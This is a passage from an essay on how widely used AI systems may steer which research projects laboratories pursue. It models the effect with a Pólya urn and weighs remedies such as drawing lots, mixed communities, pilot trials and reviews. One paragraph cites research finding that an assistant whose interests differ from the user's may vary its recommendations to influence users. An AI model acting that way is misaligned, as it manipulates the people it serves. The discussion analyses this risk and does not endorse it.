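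This is a good reason not to judge AI advice against an imaginary neutral order. But it doesn't support premise 4, because a supervisor's influence on a student is real too. Khosrowi adds that automation can spread one set of faults much more widely, though developers may find it easier to correct faults in a system than in people.

Jeannot (2026) develops the argument about scale in *The Industrialization of Research*. Funders, governments and fashion all influence what scientists study, but thousands of researchers still follow their own curiosity, so research isn't all pushed in the same direction. Jeannot worries that large AI projects will concentrate the pressure. The main example is the Genesis Mission, a US programme to connect AI systems and supercomputers across 17 national laboratories. Its priorities include energy, materials and biology, but not climate science. People chose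 those priorities, so the example is as much about government funding as about AI. Still, it shows how a few decisions could affect many laboratories for as long as the machines last.

Human and AI advisers differ mainly in how correlated their advice is. A thousand supervisors will favour many different projects, but a thousand researchers who consult the same AI system may all be pointed to the same ones. Search engines are the hardest case to fit into this distinction, because many researchers already use the same few, and these may well have influenced the direction of science for years. But search engines rank papers rather than projects, so they leave researchers more of the decision about what to do next than AI advisers do.

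### How the factors combine

An adviser's influence depends on how often people follow the advice, how consistent it is from person to person, how early it comes, and how long its effects last. The Pólya urn, a model in which each draw adds a ball of the colour drawn, can combine these factors in one calculation.

The urn starts with one maroon ball and one brown ball. Suppose advice fixes each of the first ten draws with probability 0.2, always in favour of maroon, and the other draws are random as usual. If the urn holds n balls after a draw, the advice on that draw multiplies brown's expected share by 1 − 0.2/n. After ten draws that share is

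0.5 × (1 − 0.2/3) × (1 − 0.2/4) × … × (1 − 0.2/12) ≈ 0.36

Later draws don't change the expected share, so maroon's expected final share is about 64%. At first, half of the draws that the advice fixes would have been maroon anyway, so uptake, the share of choices the advice changes, is only about 10%.

The table changes one part of this example at a time.

| Change to the example | Maroon's expected share |
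|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| Advice fixes 10% of the ten draws | 57% |
| Advice fixes 37% of the ten draws | 73% |
| Advice favours maroon three times in four, and brown otherwise | 57% |
| Advice covers draws 101 to 110, starting from an even split | 51% |
| Earlier draws have no influence on later ones (after 1,000 draws) | 50.1% |
| Advice continues on every draw (after 1,000 draws) | 85% |

The figure of 37% matches how far the pension advice shifted portfolios. Timing makes a large difference. Fixing all of draws 101 to 110 would give maroon an expected share of only about 54%, roughly the same as fixing 5% of the first ten. But an adviser that misses the start can still do harm if it never stops. In the last row, maroon's share keeps rising towards 100% because nothing offsets the advice.

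The expected share can also hide the effect of correlation. Suppose a single AI system tosses a coin once to decide which colour to favour, then gives every laboratory the same advice. Maroon's expected share is 50% averaged over the toss, but 64% if the coin lands one way and 36% if it lands the other. If the system tossed a new coin for each laboratory, this gap between the two colours would not appear.

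These numbers illustrate how the factors work together and do not measure the influence of any real system. The 20% is an assumption, and nobody knows how closely a field of research resembles this urn. A field where good results quickly displace bad ones may not resemble it at all.

### What would reduce the influence

A laboratory could draw lots among projects that are nearly equal. This makes laboratories' choices less correlated, provided that each draws its own lots and doesn't copy a random order from a shared system. The delay is small. Suppose two projects have success chances of 50% and 48%, each takes two years, and the laboratory stops at the first success. The laboratory runs 1.50 projects on average if it starts with the better one and 1.52 if it starts with the other. Choosing at random therefore adds an average of 0.01 projects, or about a week. If the chances were 50% and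 30%, the average delay would be about ten weeks, so lots make sense only when the projects are close.

Randomness alone doesn't protect a laboratory from an assistant's influence. Banchio's research found that an assistant whose interests differ from the user's may do better by varying its questions and recommendations, because a fixed approach fails with some users. Whether randomness is a safeguard depends on who controls it and whether the laboratory knows about it.

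Consulting several AI systems also lowers correlation, but only to the extent that their mistakes differ, and leading models tend to make similar ones. Jeannot makes the same point about AI systems that check one another's results, since a system that shares an error can't really test for it. Heidari and Mohseni recommend publicly governed or open models for science. These would make the influence more accountable, but a public model trained on the same papers might still recommend the same research.

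It may help more if some researchers don't consult AI at all. In *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization*, O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues simulated communities of 100 researchers, each looking for the best combination of 20 yes-or-no choices about methods and beliefs. The value of each choice depended on five others, so a change that helped one researcher could hurt another. Researchers could experiment, copy a colleague or ask an AI system. A shared system passed on part of a successful researcher's combination. A personalised system tested all 16 combinations of four choices and gave each researcher the one that suited them best.

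In one set of simulations, the shared system did about as well as the personalised one at first, but the researchers soon became too similar and settled on a worse solution. Personalised advice worked best when researchers used it sparingly. When they used it at three quarters of the opportunities, they also got stuck. Under heavy use, a mixed community did best, with half of the researchers using the personalised system. The other half kept experimenting, and everyone could copy what they found. However, O'Brien and colleagues found that heavy use of personalised advice helped when each choice depended on ten others instead of five.

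This is a simulation, and it deals more with advice about how to do research than about what to do first. But it suggests that a field that kept some laboratories away from AI advice might progress more slowly in the first years and do better later, so funders could easily draw the wrong conclusion from a short trial.

Early advice has less influence if a field runs small parallel trials of both options before anyone commits to one, because both options then have some evidence behind them whatever the first recommendations are. We can represent this by starting the urn with ten balls of each colour instead of one. The same advice on the next ten draws then raises maroon's expected share to 54% rather than 64%.

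Trials take more time than drawing lots. If the laboratory with ten two-year projects ran a pilot of each, and each pilot took a twentieth of the project's work, the pilots would take a year in total. Some of that work would count towards the full projects, and the results might show which ones to drop. A pilot can also mislead, as an early test of neural networks on unsuitable machines would have. Trials are therefore most worthwhile when they take little work and the projects compete for the same users or equipment.

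Scheduled reviews reduce how long an early choice lasts. In List's model, the order matters because earlier decisions bind later ones, and a review suspends that rule. The head of the laboratory would look at all three propositions together and see that one must be dropped. The committee would see this too, but it might still be unable to decide, because each member would drop a different one. A two-week review after every two-year project would take about 2% of the laboratory's time, or 20 weeks over twenty years. Changing direction after a review would lose more time, because some earlier work would be wasted.

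A review helps only if it includes the projects that the laboratory never started. Those projects have no results to discuss and no staff to argue for them, so they are easily overlooked. The staff should also rank the projects on their own before asking for advice. If they only ask the same AI system again, they may repeat its original preference with more confidence.

### Deliberate steering or attempted neutrality

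These remedies limit an adviser's influence, but sometimes that influence is worth using. An adviser that sends a few laboratories to a neglected method can help everyone find out whether the method is good. One that puts a vaccine ahead of research that could make viruses more dangerous may prevent a disaster, so drawing lots between those two projects would be a serious mistake, even though it would be neutral in a sense.

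An AI ranking of projects that is meant to be neutral can also hide a choice about which research to favour. Ranking by chance of success favours safe projects over long shots, and ranking by expected citations favours fashionable ones. Khosrowi therefore argues that if these systems can't avoid steering research, developers should say so and manage it openly. Researchers could then at least disagree with the aim of the steering.

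The main objection to deliberate steering is that people disagree about which ends are good, and their views change, as they seem to have done about superintelligence since 2002. If one widely used system had steered science by the earlier view, its mistake would have affected thousands of laboratories at once. Deliberate steering makes laboratories more likely to make the same mistakes unless different advisers pursue different aims.

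Heidari and Mohseni would leave the aims to public deliberation, even if an AI system could predict the outcome. They compare this to an election, where a perfect forecast of the winner would not replace the vote because the result gets its authority from people having deliberated and voted. They accept that deliberation is slow and would reserve it for important decisions. For example, a public body might decide that protective technologies should come before the dangers they protect against, but let each laboratory choose its own first experiment.

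That suggests using deliberate steering where people broadly agree on the aim and delay could do lasting harm. The adviser should state the aim, and laboratories should be able to see how the ranking would look without the steering. Where two eye drugs look equally promising and nobody can give a good reason to prefer one, there is no agreed aim to steer towards, and it is better for each laboratory to choose at random than for all of them to follow the same small preference.
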